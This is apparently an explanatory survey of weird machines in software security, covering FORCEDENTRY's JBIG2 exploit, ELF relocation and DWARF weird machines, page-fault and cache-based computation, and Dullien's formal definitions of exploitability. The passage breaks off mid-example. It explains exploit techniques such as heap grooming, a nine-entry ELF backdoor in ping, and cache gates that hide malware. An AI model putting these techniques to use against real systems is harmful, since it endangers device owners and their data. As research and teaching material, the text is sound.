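Erik Poll, a computer scientist at Radboud University, accepts that input handling is the main problem in software security but thinks LangSec's original account covers only half of it. In *Secure input handling*, he distinguishes buggy parsing from unintended parsing. A buffer overflow in a PDF viewer is buggy parsing, because the viewer is designed to parse PDF files but does it incorrectly.

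Unintended parsing happens when a program forwards data to another component that interprets it as a command. Suppose an online bookshop stores readers' reviews and inserts them into its web pages. An attacker submits a review containing a script. The shop's software treats the review as text, but each visitor's browser runs the script. The browser's parser is working correctly and the attacker has abused a feature, so replacing the parser with a provably correct one would not prevent the attack.

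Poll's distinction matters for weird machines because engineers deliberately built the computer that runs the attacker's script. The browser's JavaScript engine is a documented, Turing-complete interpreter, but a book review was never meant to reach it. Attackers who find such a path don't need to assemble memory writes out of an allocator's bookkeeping.

Poll endorses LangSec's remedy for buggy parsing, which is a formal specification and a generated parser. He blames unintended parsing on the habit of storing everything as strings. A string may hold a user name, a file path or a piece of HTML, and the program doesn't record which. He recommends giving each kind of data its own type, so that the compiler or runtime rejects any attempt to pass a reader's text to an interface that expects trusted HTML. Google's Chrome browser has a version of this called Trusted Types, which lets outside text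 reach the dangerous interfaces only after a vetted function has checked or encoded it.

LangSec researchers can answer that forwarding data is also a language problem. The bookshop writes a web page and the browser reads it, but the two programs differ on where the review ends and the page's own markup begins. On this view, injection is a parser differential between a program that writes a language and one that reads it, and the remedy is to generate both the parser and the code that writes output from the grammar. McHammer, a companion to Hammer for Java, does this by producing a parser and an "unparser" from one grammar. The unparser encodes outgoing data so that it cannot change the structure of the surrounding message. This answer works where the receiving language has a grammar that separates data from commands, as HTML and SQL do.

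## Where have weird machines been found, and how much can they compute?

Return-oriented programming showed that attackers can combine weird instructions into a full programming language. Researchers have since built computers out of program loaders, exception handlers and the processor's error handling. Most of these were laboratory demonstrations, but the most instructive weird machine comes from a real attack.

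### FORCEDENTRY

Citizen Lab (2021), a Canadian research group, was examining a Saudi activist's phone when it found an exploit that infects Apple devices through iMessage. The phone carried Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group. Citizen Lab named the exploit FORCEDENTRY and believes it had been in use since at least February 2021. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Apple fixed the bug on September 13, 2021. In December, Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, published an analysis of how the exploit worked.

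The attack exploited the way iMessage handled animated GIFs. Apple wanted them to loop forever, so iMessage made an edited copy of any incoming image whose name ended in .gif before it displayed the message. To make the copy, it decoded the image and redrew it, using a library that guessed the format from the file's contents and ignored its name. A feature meant only for GIFs therefore accepted more than 20 formats. LangSec researchers warn about this kind of gap between intended and accepted inputs. NSO sent a PDF with a name ending in .gif, and the PDF contained a JBIG2 image.

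JBIG2 dates from the late 1990s and compresses black-and-white scans of text. Its files consist of segments, which the decoder carries out in order, like drawing commands. To save space, a file can store the shape of a letter once, and the decoder draws it wherever a similar shape occurs. Scanned letters are never quite identical, so the file can also store corrections. The decoder combines each correction with the pixels already there, using the logical operator AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. XOR, for example, flips every pixel that the correction marks and leaves the others unchanged.

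A black-and-white pixel is a single bit, so a correction is already a row of logic gates. Normally these gates can only change the picture. NSO used a bug to aim them at the rest of memory:

1. The decoder counts the shapes that a segment refers to in a 32-bit integer. The crafted file pushes the count past the largest number that fits, so it wraps around to a small one, and the decoder reserves far too little memory.
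2. The decoder then fills this memory with pointers to the shapes. Left alone, it would write more than 32 gigabytes and crash. But the attacker has arranged the heap so that the first surplus pointers land on the decoder's own list of segments. The decoder consults that list as it copies, finds entries of the wrong type and stops copying.
3. The last three surplus pointers land on the record that describes the current page, and they replace the page's height with a very large number.

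The decoder checks drawing commands against the recorded height, so it now accepts positions far below the bottom of the page. The rows of a page are stored one after another in memory, so a "pixel" below the last row is a bit of whatever data comes next. The attacker can reach the record describing the page this way, and uses a few more drawing commands to overwrite its width, height and row length. The attacker can then draw at any distance from the page in memory.

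To turn a correction into a single gate, the attacker shrinks it to one pixel and places it on a chosen bit of memory. The decoder combines the two bits and stores the result. The four operators suffice for any logic circuit, because XOR with 1 reverses a bit, and reversing the output of an AND gives a gate called NAND:

| a | b | a AND b | (a AND b) XOR 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
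| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers can build every other gate from NANDs, and arithmetic circuits from gates. A textbook adder works through two numbers bit by bit from the right. If a and b are the bits at one position and c is the carry from the position before, the sum bit is a XOR b XOR c, and the next carry is (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)). The circuit computes a XOR b only once, so it uses five gates per position, or 320 for two 64-bit numbers.

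NSO's file contained over 70,000 segment commands for such bit operations. Together they defined a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. This computer searched memory and did arithmetic on what it found. Its instructions were the segment commands, and its memory was that of the process decoding the image.

NSO needed the arithmetic because iOS loads software at unpredictable addresses. An attacker who exploits a browser can work out addresses in JavaScript. An attacker who exploits a server can often make it disclose its memory layout and then calculate the addresses on their own computer, as in jp's heap attack. FORCEDENTRY used a file format that has no scripts and a decoder that reads each file once, so it had to do the calculation inside the image.

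The circuit's only purpose was to build a fake object in memory, as Beer and Groß (2022) explain in a second article. When the process disposed of that object, Apple's software unpacked and evaluated an expression hidden in the image. The expression was in a query language that programmers use to filter lists, and which has been able to call arbitrary methods since 2007. The rest of the attack was in effect a script, which deleted the GIF file to hide the evidence and then passed a second expression to a process outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain the damage. The second expression sent the phone's model and software version to a server, downloaded the next stage and evaluated it. Up to that point the attackers had not run any machine code of their own.

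*What are Weird Machines?*, Bratus's web page, calls FORCEDENTRY "an almost pure example of a weird machine used in an actual exploit". That is a fair description of the image decoder, but the second half of the exploit is closer to what Poll calls unintended parsing, because Apple built the expression interpreter on purpose and the attackers found a way to reach it.

### Programs hidden in metadata

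FORCEDENTRY's computer depended on a memory bug. Other weird machines run on well-formed data, in software that processes it as documented.

On Linux, a program file in the standard ELF format contains machine code along with tables for the loader, the software that prepares a program to run. Libraries can end up at different addresses each time, so the loader has to patch addresses into the program before it starts. The file lists these patches as relocation entries. Many of them refer to symbols, which are records that hold a name, a value and a size. Shapiro, Bratus and Smith (2013), in *"Weird Machines" in ELF*, turned relocation entries into an instruction set, with symbols as the registers. They used three of the 37 types of entry that the specification defines:

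| Type of entry | What the loader does | Weird instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RELATIVE | Writes a constant to an address | Move a constant |
| COPY | Copies bytes from the place a symbol points to | Move from memory |
| SYM | Writes a symbol's value plus a constant | Add |

Jumps were harder, because the loader reads the entries in order and has no command for skipping. It stops when it reaches the address in a variable called `end`, then moves on to the next file in a linked list. To jump, the crafted entries change the list so that the same file comes next, set the recorded position of its relocation table to the jump's destination, and set `end` to 0. The 0 makes the loader stop reading the current table and move on to the same file again, where it starts reading at the destination.

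A computer also needs jumps that depend on a condition. Shapiro and colleagues built these using a kind of symbol whose value the loader can obtain in two ways. If one field of the symbol is zero, the loader takes the value as it stands. Otherwise it treats the value as the address of a function, calls the function and takes the result. They chose the address of a function that returns 0, copied the number to be tested into the field and had the loader write the outcome to `end`. If the number is zero, `end` receives a high address and the loader continues to the next entry. Otherwise, `end` receives 0 and the loader jumps.

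With these instructions they wrote Cobbler, a compiler that translates Brainfuck, a tiny Turing-complete language, into relocation entries and symbols. Cobbler leaves out Brainfuck's input and output commands. The loader runs the compiled program before the real program starts.

Their practical demonstration was far simpler. `ping`, the standard tool for testing network connections, starts with full administrator rights and gives them up almost at once by calling `setuid`. Shapiro and colleagues added entries that replaced this function with a harmless one, so `ping` kept those rights. Other entries replaced a text-comparison function with one that launches programs, so `ping` treated one of its command-line options as the name of a program to run as administrator. The backdoor took nine relocation entries and one symbol, and the program's code was unchanged. To install it, an attacker must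 first be able to modify the file.

Exception handling offers similar opportunities. When a C++ program runs into an error, it can abandon the current function and return control to an earlier one that can handle the error. The runtime restores the earlier function's registers by following instructions stored in a format called DWARF. In *Exploiting the Hard-Working DWARF*, Oakley and Bratus (2011) point out that these instructions are a Turing-complete bytecode that can calculate register values from any readable data in the process. The interpreter comes with the standard GNU C++ runtime. They say crafted bytecode can perform almost any computation, including one call to a library or to the operating system.

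The DWARF machine is less weird than the ELF one because its designers meant it to be an interpreter, though they expected people to use it only for restoring registers. Both machines can hide malicious behavior from tools that look for it in a program's code. Shapiro and colleagues describe one scheme for signing ELF files that doesn't sign the metadata that locates the signed parts, so an attacker can change that metadata.

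### Computing inside the processor

An x86 processor uses tables in memory to translate the addresses a program uses into physical ones. If a table has no valid entry for an address, the processor raises a page fault, looks up the address of a handler in another table and tries to run the handler. Bangert, Bratus and colleagues (2013), in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, gave the handler an invalid address too, so trying to run it causes another fault, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each fault changes memory, even though the processor never completes an instruction.

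Their machine has one instruction, which subtracts 1 from a number, stores the result and continues in one of two places, depending on whether the number was already 0. The processor carries it out as follows:

1. On a fault, the processor loads a set of register values from memory. The crafted tables make it take the stack pointer from the cell that holds the number.
2. The processor pushes an error code onto the stack, which lowers the stack pointer by 4. The machine represents its numbers as multiples of 4, so this subtracts 1.
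3. The processor tries to fetch the handler's first instruction and faults again. Before loading the next set of registers it saves the current one, and the tables direct the lowered stack pointer to the destination cell.
4. If the number was 0, the push fails. The processor then raises a double fault, for which the tables specify a different continuation.

Each memory cell holds a 10-bit number and takes up a whole page of physical memory. Each instruction is a set of tables. Bangert and colleagues prove Turing-completeness by building a subtract-and-branch instruction, which earlier work had shown to be sufficient. They also ran Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbors, using 31 instructions per cell. Ordinary code drew the picture after each round.

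Bangert and colleagues say that this is neither a vulnerability in the processor nor an exploit. Only software with operating-system privileges can set up the tables, and such software already controls the computer. The demonstration matters because it refutes an assumption behind many security proofs, that a list of the instructions a processor executes captures everything it computes. The machine also behaved differently on emulators, which analysts use to imitate a processor, because none that the researchers tried reproduced all the hardware behavior it relied on.

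Other researchers compute with the cache, a small, fast store where the processor keeps copies of recently used memory. A program can't check directly whether data is in the cache, but it can time a read, which is faster if the data is there. Processors also execute instructions speculatively, before it is certain that the results will be needed. If the results aren't needed, the processor discards them, but any data the instructions brought into the cache stays there. Evtyushkin, Benjamin and colleagues (2021), in *Computing with Time*, built logic gates from these changes to the cache.

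In such a gate, a bit is 1 if a certain memory location is in the cache and 0 if it isn't. For an AND, speculative code reads two input locations and then fetches an output location. If both inputs are in the cache, the code reaches the fetch before the processor cancels the speculation, and the output enters the cache. If either input is missing, the read takes too long for the code to reach the fetch, so the output isn't cached.

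Evtyushkin and colleagues used their machine to conceal malware that decrypts and runs its payload only after receiving a trigger. One payload stole a file of password data, and another gave the attacker remote control through a command shell. The later magazine version of *Computing with Time* stresses that the machine computes with events that conventional analysis tools cannot observe. The malware's code must already be running on the victim's computer, so the attacker needs another way to break in.

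The gates are also unreliable, because other activity on the processor disturbs the cache. The first design depended on an extension found only in some Intel processors. A later one works on Intel, AMD and ARM processors, is 95 to 99 percent accurate, and has an XOR gate about seven times faster. Even that accuracy is poor for a program, which needs many gates. If errors are independent and any error spoils the result, a circuit of 100 gates, each 99 percent accurate, succeeds in about 37 percent of runs, and a circuit of 1,000 such gates succeeds in about one run in 23,000.

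Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2024) tackled this problem in *Bending microarchitectural weird machines towards practicality*. Their design, Flexo, represents each bit by the difference between two "wires", which makes errors easy to detect and means that flipping a bit takes almost no computation. It corrects the remaining errors by voting, and its compiler saves programmers from building circuits by hand. The researchers built a 4-bit arithmetic unit, one round of the hash function SHA-1, several cryptographic applications and a tool that disguises ordinary programs by packing them. Even so, Wang, Brown and colleagues called the existing machines very limited when they presented *Transient Architectural Execution* in May 2026.

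### A disputed case: TLS

In an August 2026 preprint, *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues extend the idea to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. They claim that any TLS library with the usual features for storing and resuming sessions is Turing-complete, but what they built is more modest.

Collins and colleagues wrote a server that releases a secret only over strongly encrypted connections, but checks the encryption strength just once, when a client first connects. Their attacking client connects with a strong cipher, passes the check, and then switches the same connection to a weaker cipher using renegotiation, a legitimate feature of older TLS versions. The server doesn't repeat the check, and it sent the secret in every trial. They also wrote a defensive client that compares the connection with its original properties at every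 read, and it detected the same downgrade.

Both programs use unmodified functions from OpenSSL 1.1.1w, a version that no longer receives security updates. The flaw is in the server, which Collins and colleagues wrote to be vulnerable. The attack only lets the client get around a rule about cipher strength, although they call it an authentication bypass. It clearly shows how legitimate operations can cause harm when run in an unexpected order, but it involves almost no computation.

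Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they only sketch a proof of Turing-completeness and haven't encoded an actual Turing machine. They list functions that store data, do arithmetic, make decisions and repeat steps, and infer that together these can simulate any Turing machine.

The gap is serious because a thermostat also stores a setting, compares numbers, makes a decision and repeats, yet it is only a finite-state machine. A proof would have to show that the memory can grow without limit and that someone can choose which computation to run. The vulnerable server's only relevant memory is a yes-or-no flag for each connection, and a client can't program it to do anything beyond what its C code already does. Shapiro and colleagues, by contrast, have a compiler as evidence for their claim.

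Collins and colleagues also argue that BoringSSL, Google's version of the library, would block the attack because it restricts renegotiation. They base this on BoringSSL's documentation and did not test it.

### What Turing-completeness shows

A proof that a weird machine is Turing-complete doesn't establish how dangerous it is, because weird machines differ in what an attacker must already have before using them.

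| Machine | Memory | Instructions | What the attacker needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBIG2 decoder | Bits of the process's memory | Segment commands | The victim's phone number or username |
| ELF loader | Symbols and process memory | Relocation entries | Permission to modify the program file |
| DWARF interpreter | Registers and process memory | Bytecode | Control of the exception data |
| Page faults | 10-bit cells, one per page | Sets of processor tables | Control of the operating system |
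| Processor cache | Presence or absence of data in the cache | Speculative code | Code running on the computer |

The machine in the first row did by far the most damage, but nobody has shown that it is Turing-complete. Beer and Groß describe it as computationally equivalent to JavaScript, which is a stronger claim than the construction they explain supports. NAND gates can express any logical function of a fixed number of bits, and the attack needed only an adder, a comparator and enough gates. But a list of gates that the decoder runs once, in order, always finishes, and it can't handle a larger problem unless the attacker sends a longer file. Turing-completeness also requires a way to repeat steps without limit. NSO could perhaps have added one by making the circuit overwrite the decoder's position in the file, but the published analysis describes a single pass.

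Many harmful attacks need even less computation. The backdoor in `ping` contains no loop, and Heartbleed leaks private keys with one weird instruction that computes nothing. NSO itself later attacked iMessage without building a computer in the image decoder. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes the attack, which was also zero-click and used a crafted WebP image. Decoding the image wrote one 32-bit value 88 bytes past the end of a table and then failed. Because of the similarities to the earlier attack, the analyst had first guessed that the attackers had built another weird machine out of the format's features, but this "turned out to be completely wrong".

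Turing-completeness also doesn't guarantee that a machine can do harm, because harm also depends on what the machine can access. Shapiro and colleagues list other systems that people have shown to be Turing-complete, including the card game Magic: The Gathering and web pages made only of HTML and CSS. The card game can simulate any computer, but that doesn't give it access to anyone's data. The page-fault machine can in principle compute anything, but its published version can write only four bytes on each page of memory and would need another primitive to read and write freely. The heap write from Phrack computes nothing but can give an attacker control of the whole process.

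Shapiro and colleagues make the same point in their own paper, where they call it a mistake to regard a Turing-complete machine as more dangerous in practice than a finite automaton that gives the attacker administrator access. They describe Turing-completeness as an "estimation from above" of the attacker's power. It means that no computation is out of reach, but not that an attacker needs such power or can use it.

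Turing-completeness matters to defenders as an upper limit on what a weird machine can compute. Because a Turing-complete language can be compiled into relocation entries, no tool can predict for every ELF file what its metadata will make the loader do. Shapiro and colleagues ask whether metadata might be easier to analyze than code, but their compiler implies that in general it isn't. As with scripts, defenders can still use a cautious filter, such as one that rejects any file whose relocation entries write to the loader's own tables. Turing-completeness also matters to an attacker who wants to hide an arbitrary program, as in *Computing with Time*, or who has to finish a calculation without outside help.

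*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published alongside the magazine version of *Computing with Time*, calls exploitability a deep computational property of systems and says that no modern system is "only and exactly what it was meant to be". The range of examples, from file formats to processor hardware, makes this claim plausible for large systems with many features. But researchers chose these targets because they looked promising, and they seldom publish searches that found nothing, so the examples can't show how common powerful weird machines are.

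Dullien, too, rejects Turing-completeness as the test of an exploit. His criterion is whether a sequence of inputs makes the target violate a security property.

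## How can "weird machine" and "exploit" be defined exactly?

Exploit writers worked for decades without an exact definition of "exploit". Dullien (2016), in the conference slides *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, lists informal definitions ranging from "I recognize an exploit when I see it" to "When you overwrite EIP", the instruction pointer of x86 processors. He argues that without a proper definition, nobody can settle practical disputes, such as whether an extra check in the allocator will stop exploits because it breaks the technique described in Phrack, or whether a bug is harmless because it changes only a single bit.

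Dullien supplies the missing definitions in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, a 2017 preprint that an IEEE journal later published. Bratus's page *What are Weird Machines?* lists the paper under "Beginnings of formalism".

### The intended machine

To define a flaw in a program, we need some idea of the program without the flaw. Dullien therefore begins with the flawless version, which he calls the intended finite-state machine and which, by definition, does only what its designer wants. The designer has only a general-purpose computer, so a programmer writes software that makes the computer imitate the intended machine. A finite-state machine is enough to describe the intended program because every real computer has finite memory.

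His example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 password-secret pairs. Passwords and secrets are both nonzero 32-bit numbers. A client who sends a new password with a secret adds that pair to the store. A client who sends a stored password with any nonzero number receives the matching secret, and the server deletes the pair.

A finite-state machine that also produces output is called a transducer, and it has seven parts:

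| Part | Meaning | In the password server |
|---|---|---|
| Q | The states | One for each possible content of the store |
| i | The initial state | The empty store |
| F | The final states | None, since the server runs indefinitely |
| Σ | The possible inputs | Pairs of 32-bit numbers |
| Δ | The possible outputs | 32-bit numbers |
| δ | The rule that gives the next state for each state and input | Add a pair, remove a pair or change nothing |
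| σ | The rule that gives the output for each state and input | A secret, or 0 as an error message |

### Sane, transitory and weird states

The simpler of Dullien's two programs for this server keeps its pairs in a row of 5,000 memory slots. A state of the computer consists of everything in memory, the program and the line that will run next. Two mappings connect these states with those of the intended machine (θ stands for the intended machine, cpu for the computer, and P for "the set of all subsets of"):

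```
instantiation   γ : Q_θ   →  P(Q_cpu)
abstraction     α : Q_cpu →  Q_θ        (partial)
```

The instantiation mapping γ takes an intended state to all the computer states that can represent it, and there are usually many. If the store holds two pairs, the program can keep them in any two slots, which gives 5,000 × 4,999 arrangements, or almost 25 million. The abstraction mapping α goes the other way, from a computer state to the intended state it represents. It is partial because many computer states represent no intended state. Dullien calls a computer state sane if α is defined for it.

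A computer needs several steps to imitate one transition of the intended machine, and the states in between may not represent any of that machine's states. Such an intermediate state is transitory if the computer is certain to complete the transition before producing any output, whatever further input arrives. Every state that is neither sane nor transitory is weird.

The same memory contents can fall into different classes:

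| What the server is doing | Contents of the slot | Class of state |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for input | Password 7, secret 40 | Sane |
| Storing the pair (7, 40), with the password written but not yet the secret | Password 7, secret 0 | Transitory |
| Waiting for input | Password 7, secret 0 | Weird |

In the last row, no code is about to write the missing secret, and the intended machine never stores a secret of 0. The conditions on input and output matter for programs that do several things at once. If another part of the server could answer a request between the two writes, the half-written pair would not be transitory, and the server would be in a weird state.

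Programming errors, such as buffer overflows, are probably the most common source of weird states. Hardware faults can also cause them. In the Rowhammer attack, repeated access to one part of a memory chip flips bits in a neighboring part. Dullien also lists transcription errors, as when a failing disk corrupts the stored program. Xu (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a software security course at the University of Waterloo, sorts faults by the stage between specification and execution at which they occur. The fault lies with the developer if the source code departs from the specification, with the compiler if the machine code departs from the source code, and with the hardware if the execution departs from the machine code.

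Proving a program correct doesn't make it safe from exploitation, because weird states can come from outside the software. In his slides, Dullien takes "provably correct" to mean that software alone can't lead the computer into a weird state. A program is non-exploitable if every weird state that a given attacker can reach leads back to a harmless sane one. He proves that one version of the password server has this property.

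### Inputs as instructions

A programmer thinks of the code as the program and the inputs as its data. An attacker can't change the code but can choose the inputs. From the attacker's side the inputs are the program, and they operate on the contents of memory. Both views fit the same exchange with the password server:

| Client sends | Store afterwards | Output | Defender's view | Attacker's view |
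|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 40) | (7, 40) | None | The code stores a pair | A write instruction puts 40 under the name 7 |
| (9, 55) | (7, 40), (9, 55) | None | The code stores a pair | A write instruction puts 55 under the name 9 |
| (7, 1) | (9, 55) | 40 | The code looks up a password | A read instruction fetches 40 and erases it |

Dullien says the two views are mathematically the same. In ordinary use, the attacker's view is true but unimportant, because every input takes the server from one sane state to another. In the same sense, a customer "programs" a vending machine with coins.

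The attacker's view becomes useful once the target is in a weird state. The target's code usually can't detect this, so it runs the same steps it would in a sane state. The allocator in the Phrack heap attack did this when it removed the forged chunk from its list.

Dullien defines the weird machine as the computing device that arises when the target's emulated transitions operate on weird states. It also has seven parts, in the same order as before:

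```
(Q_weird, q_init, Q_sane ∪ Q_trans, Σ′, Δ′, δ′, σ′)
```

A weird machine's states are the weird states, and it starts in q_init, the first weird state the attacker enters. Sane and transitory states are its final states, because the program resumes emulating the intended machine when it reaches one. Its inputs and outputs may differ from those of the intended machine.

Dullien describes four properties of weird machines. Like the intended machine, they take their instructions from the input, but the intended machine's instructions can only reach states the designer considered safe. The weird machine's state space is unknown at the start. Its size and shape depend on the program and on q_init, so it is hard to determine whether any sequence of inputs leads to a security violation.

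The machine's computing power is also unknown. Dullien suspects that a more complex intended machine tends to produce a more powerful weird one, but he thinks implementation details matter just as much. Experts have often underestimated this power. Large parts of the security community believed that attackers could not use certain bugs in the mail server Sendmail, a copy operation with a "negative" length in the Apache web server, or random bit flips in hardware, but each was later exploited.

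Finally, the instruction set is emergent, meaning that nobody designed it. Each instruction has a precise effect, which the attacker must work out from the program and q_init. The instructions are often awkward to use, as with the heap write that always causes a second, unwanted write.

### Exploitation and security properties

In his 2011 talk, Dullien divided exploitation into setup, instantiation and programming. The mappings now give these terms exact meanings. Setup means choosing a suitable sane state, instantiation means moving from that state into q_init, and programming means choosing inputs for the weird machine. Together, these steps count as exploitation if they violate a security property of the intended machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that does this, and one vulnerability probably allows infinitely many exploits.

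A security property is a statement about sequences of states, inputs and outputs, and may involve probabilities. It must be true of the intended machine, though not every true statement about that machine is a security property. For the password server, Dullien requires that an attacker can do no better than guess. After n attempts, the attacker's chance of having obtained someone else's secret must be at most n/2³².

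This condition separates odd behavior from exploitation. A server might be waiting for input with password 7 and secret 0 stored in a slot, a state the intended machine would never have been in. If a client then sends password 7, it receives 0, the same as an error message, and the server returns to a sane state. Nobody has learned a secret, so the odd behavior is not an exploit.

Dullien's objection to Turing-completeness also depends on the condition, since a programmer can deliberately build an intended machine that simulates a general-purpose computer, and using it violates no security property. In the slides, Dullien says that researchers who want to show more power than a single violation should show that an attacker can reach any state and so violate every possible security property.

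### Where the definitions give way

Real software rarely comes with a written intended machine. Dullien remarks that programmers often work from a specification that is highly incomplete or doesn't exist. Even the password server isn't fully specified. His diagram shows that a known password leads to the secret and a full store leads to an error message, but not which rule applies when a client sends a known password to a full store. His program returns the secret. In Xu's version of the same machine, a client retrieves a secret by sending the password with a zero, a request that Dullien's program answers with an error.

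The specification of a machine this small is easy to repair, but nobody has one for a web browser. Two people with different ideas of what a browser should do may therefore disagree about whether a given attack is an exploit. The definition at least makes it clear that they disagree about the browser's intended behavior.

The mapping between intended and real states also leaves room for choice. Paykin, Mertens and colleagues point out in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019) that Dullien imposes very little structure on it. When Dullien's own program returns a secret, it sets the password in the slot to zero but leaves the secret there. His 2016 slides class a slot with no password and a nonzero secret as weird, so on that reading the program enters a weird state every time it correctly answers a request. The leftover secret is harmless because the program never reads the secret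 in a slot with no password. Paykin and colleagues argue that a state that behaves like an intended state should not count as weird, and a mapping that follows their rule would ignore the leftover secret.

Paykin and colleagues also identify attacks that Dullien's definition of exploitation leaves out. Suppose the programmer forgets to compare passwords, so the server gives the first secret in the store to anyone who asks, then deletes that password and secret. The computer has made a transition that the intended machine would not have made, but the store is in a sane state before and after. Because the computer never enters a weird state, Dullien's definition does not count this as exploitation, even though the security property has failed. Paykin and colleagues' own definition, which compares a compiled program's behavior with what its source language allows, covers wrong transitions between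 sane states.

The definition could be widened to count any violation of a security property as an exploit. Some exploits would then not be programs for a weird machine, contrary to the thesis that the definition was meant to make precise. In practice, the choice of definition matters most for mistakes in a program's logic, such as a missing permission check. It matters less for memory corruption, the subject of Dullien's paper, which nearly always involves weird states.

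Security properties must also come from outside. If the specification requires a server to stay available, an input that crashes it through a weird state is an exploit. Without that requirement, the crash is only a malfunction. Xu adds that a property must specify the attacker, since a server may be safe from someone who can only send messages but not from someone who can also flip a bit in its memory.

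Dullien's properties cover states, inputs and outputs, but not time, so they exclude most side channels, which leak information through physical effects such as how long a computation takes. When the password server stores a new pair, it searches the slots from the beginning until it finds an empty one. The search takes longer when more of the early slots are full, so a client with a precise clock could estimate how many pairs other people have stored. The server never leaves its intended path during this leak, so to treat it as a violation, the designer would have to include timing among the outputs and specify how long each request should take.

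The definitions can show that a program fails to match its design, but not that the design is bad. Xu says that the intended machine cannot, by definition, have security problems. Yet the server's 32-bit password is weak. At a million guesses a second, an attacker could try all 4.3 billion possibilities in about 72 minutes, and the server's security property explicitly allows this.

### Can a law single out exploits?

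The difficulty of saying whose intentions count also matters politically. In *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, a draft from around 2013, Bratus and Shubina respond to calls to regulate the sale of exploits as a kind of arms dealing. They argue that exploits cannot be separated from ordinary programs on technical grounds. Writing an exploit is normal programming, except that it makes a system perform computation that its engineers didn't anticipate and its vendor doesn't want, and it relies on how the system really works, even where the documentation says otherwise.

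A law on exploits would need a definition that covers exploits against everything from chip firmware to web applications. Bratus and Shubina expect the definition to rest on what these exploits have in common, which is unexpected computation that someone can reliably control. Such a definition would also cover much useful work. Debuggers and tools that patch running software divert a program from its intended path, error recovery keeps a program going after a fault, and testers trigger faults on purpose. Owners who "jailbreak" a phone to remove the maker's restrictions use actual exploits. The makers of BlackICE Defender, a firewall for Windows, had to use something resembling an exploit to integrate it with the system, and Microsoft threatened legal action.

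Bratus and Shubina also think that regulation would make software less secure. Getting an exploit to run reliably inside the target without crashing it is the most expensive part of writing one, and it also convinces vendors that a problem is real. If nobody can pay for that work, vendors can more easily dismiss a flaw as theoretical. Their example is DEP, which Microsoft presented in 2004 as protection against buffer overflows, although attackers could already get around it by reusing library code. Continued work on exploits showed what DEP could and couldn't stop.

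They cite two American laws as precedents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act at first protected government computers, then grew to cover nearly every computer in the world. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking digital copy protection, led to the arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian researcher who had exposed weaknesses in Adobe's products.

Dullien's later definition could draw the line at the violation of a security property, but the problem would remain. A phone's maker may intend it to run only approved software, while its owner wants it to run anything. Lawmakers using the definition would have to choose between these two intentions, and Bratus and Shubina warn that a vendor's security model may serve its business model.

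Their argument is strong against a law that bans exploits as a type of program, but weaker against rules about conduct, such as breaking into someone else's computer or selling to a buyer known to do so. Those rules depend on permission and purpose, which a technical definition doesn't need to capture. The two precedents show that such laws can extend too far, but they don't prove the draft's claim that every attempt at regulation must cause "irreparable harm".

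One of their supporting claims, that exploits are only weakly connected to surveillance, has become less convincing. They argue that most internet surveillance uses interception equipment built into the network, and that a government that wants to spy on a particular device can often get hold of it. But NSO's customers used FORCEDENTRY to install spyware on an activist's phone without touching it.

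## Can a program be proved safe even when an attacker can corrupt its memory?

Dullien wrote two programs for the password server that emulate the same intended machine. The choice between them matters for security only when something corrupts their memory. One stores its data in linked lists, and an attacker who flips a single well-chosen bit needs two more requests to extract another client's secret. The other uses a flat array, which is simpler but slower, and he argues that flipping a bit in it gives the attacker no real advantage.

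### The security game

To state exactly what the server must prevent, he borrows a method from cryptography, a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker commits to a strategy, in the form of a machine that reads the server's outputs and chooses the next request. The attacker may also commit to several machines and a probability of using each.
2. The defender picks a password p and a secret s at random from the 32-bit numbers.
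3. The attacker's machine sends the server n_setup requests.
4. The defender stores (p, s).
5. The attacker's machine sends n_exploit more requests.

The attacker wins if s appears anywhere in the server's outputs. The server keeps to its guessing limit if, for every strategy,

```
P(attacker wins)  ≤  (n_setup + n_exploit) / 2^32
```

An attacker who sends nine requests should win at most one game in 477 million. The attacker has to commit first because, for any given password, there is a machine with that password built in, and no server could resist all such machines.

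In step 5 of the game, the attacker may stop the program once, at any moment, flip one bit of memory and let the program continue. Cryptographers grade attackers by their abilities, such as whether they can choose the messages that someone encrypts, and Dullien grades memory corruption similarly. In his strongest model, the attacker can flip any bit at any time. In the second, the attacker can't flip bits in the seven memory cells that serve as registers, since real registers are rarely corrupted. In the third, the flip must also happen at a fixed point in the program, as it would with an ordinary bug. Dullien uses the second model. Few real attackers could time a flip so precisely, but a program that withstands this attacker also withstands anyone with less control over the flip.

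### One flip against the linked lists

The linked-list program divides memory into records of three cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next record. One list links the records in use, and another links the free ones. The addresses of the two lists' first records are in registers, which the attacker can't change, but all the other links are in ordinary memory.

To store a pair, the program takes the first record from the free list. When a client retrieves a secret, the program returns the record to the front of the list by writing the address of the previous first free record into the returned record's third cell, and the attack depends on this write.

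Dullien's figures number the cells from 0, leaving out the registers. With invented numbers for the attacker's passwords and secrets, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker stores three pairs, which fill the records at 0, 3 and 6.
2. The defender stores password D and secret S in the record at 9.
3. The attacker retrieves the pairs at 6 and 3, then stores two new ones, (21, 22) at 3 and (31, 32) at 6. The first free record is now at 12.
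4. The record at 3 links to the record at 6, so cell 5 contains the number 6. The attacker flips its lowest bit, which makes it 7 (binary 110 becomes 111).
5. The attacker sends (32, 1). The program follows the link to cell 7, takes the 32 there for a password and prints the contents of cell 8 as the secret. It then frees the supposed record by writing 12 into its third cell, which is cell 9.
6. Cell 9 held the defender's password, which is now 12. The attacker sends (12, 1) and receives S.

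The flip shifts the boundaries of a record by one cell, so that the defender's password falls inside a record the attacker can free:

```
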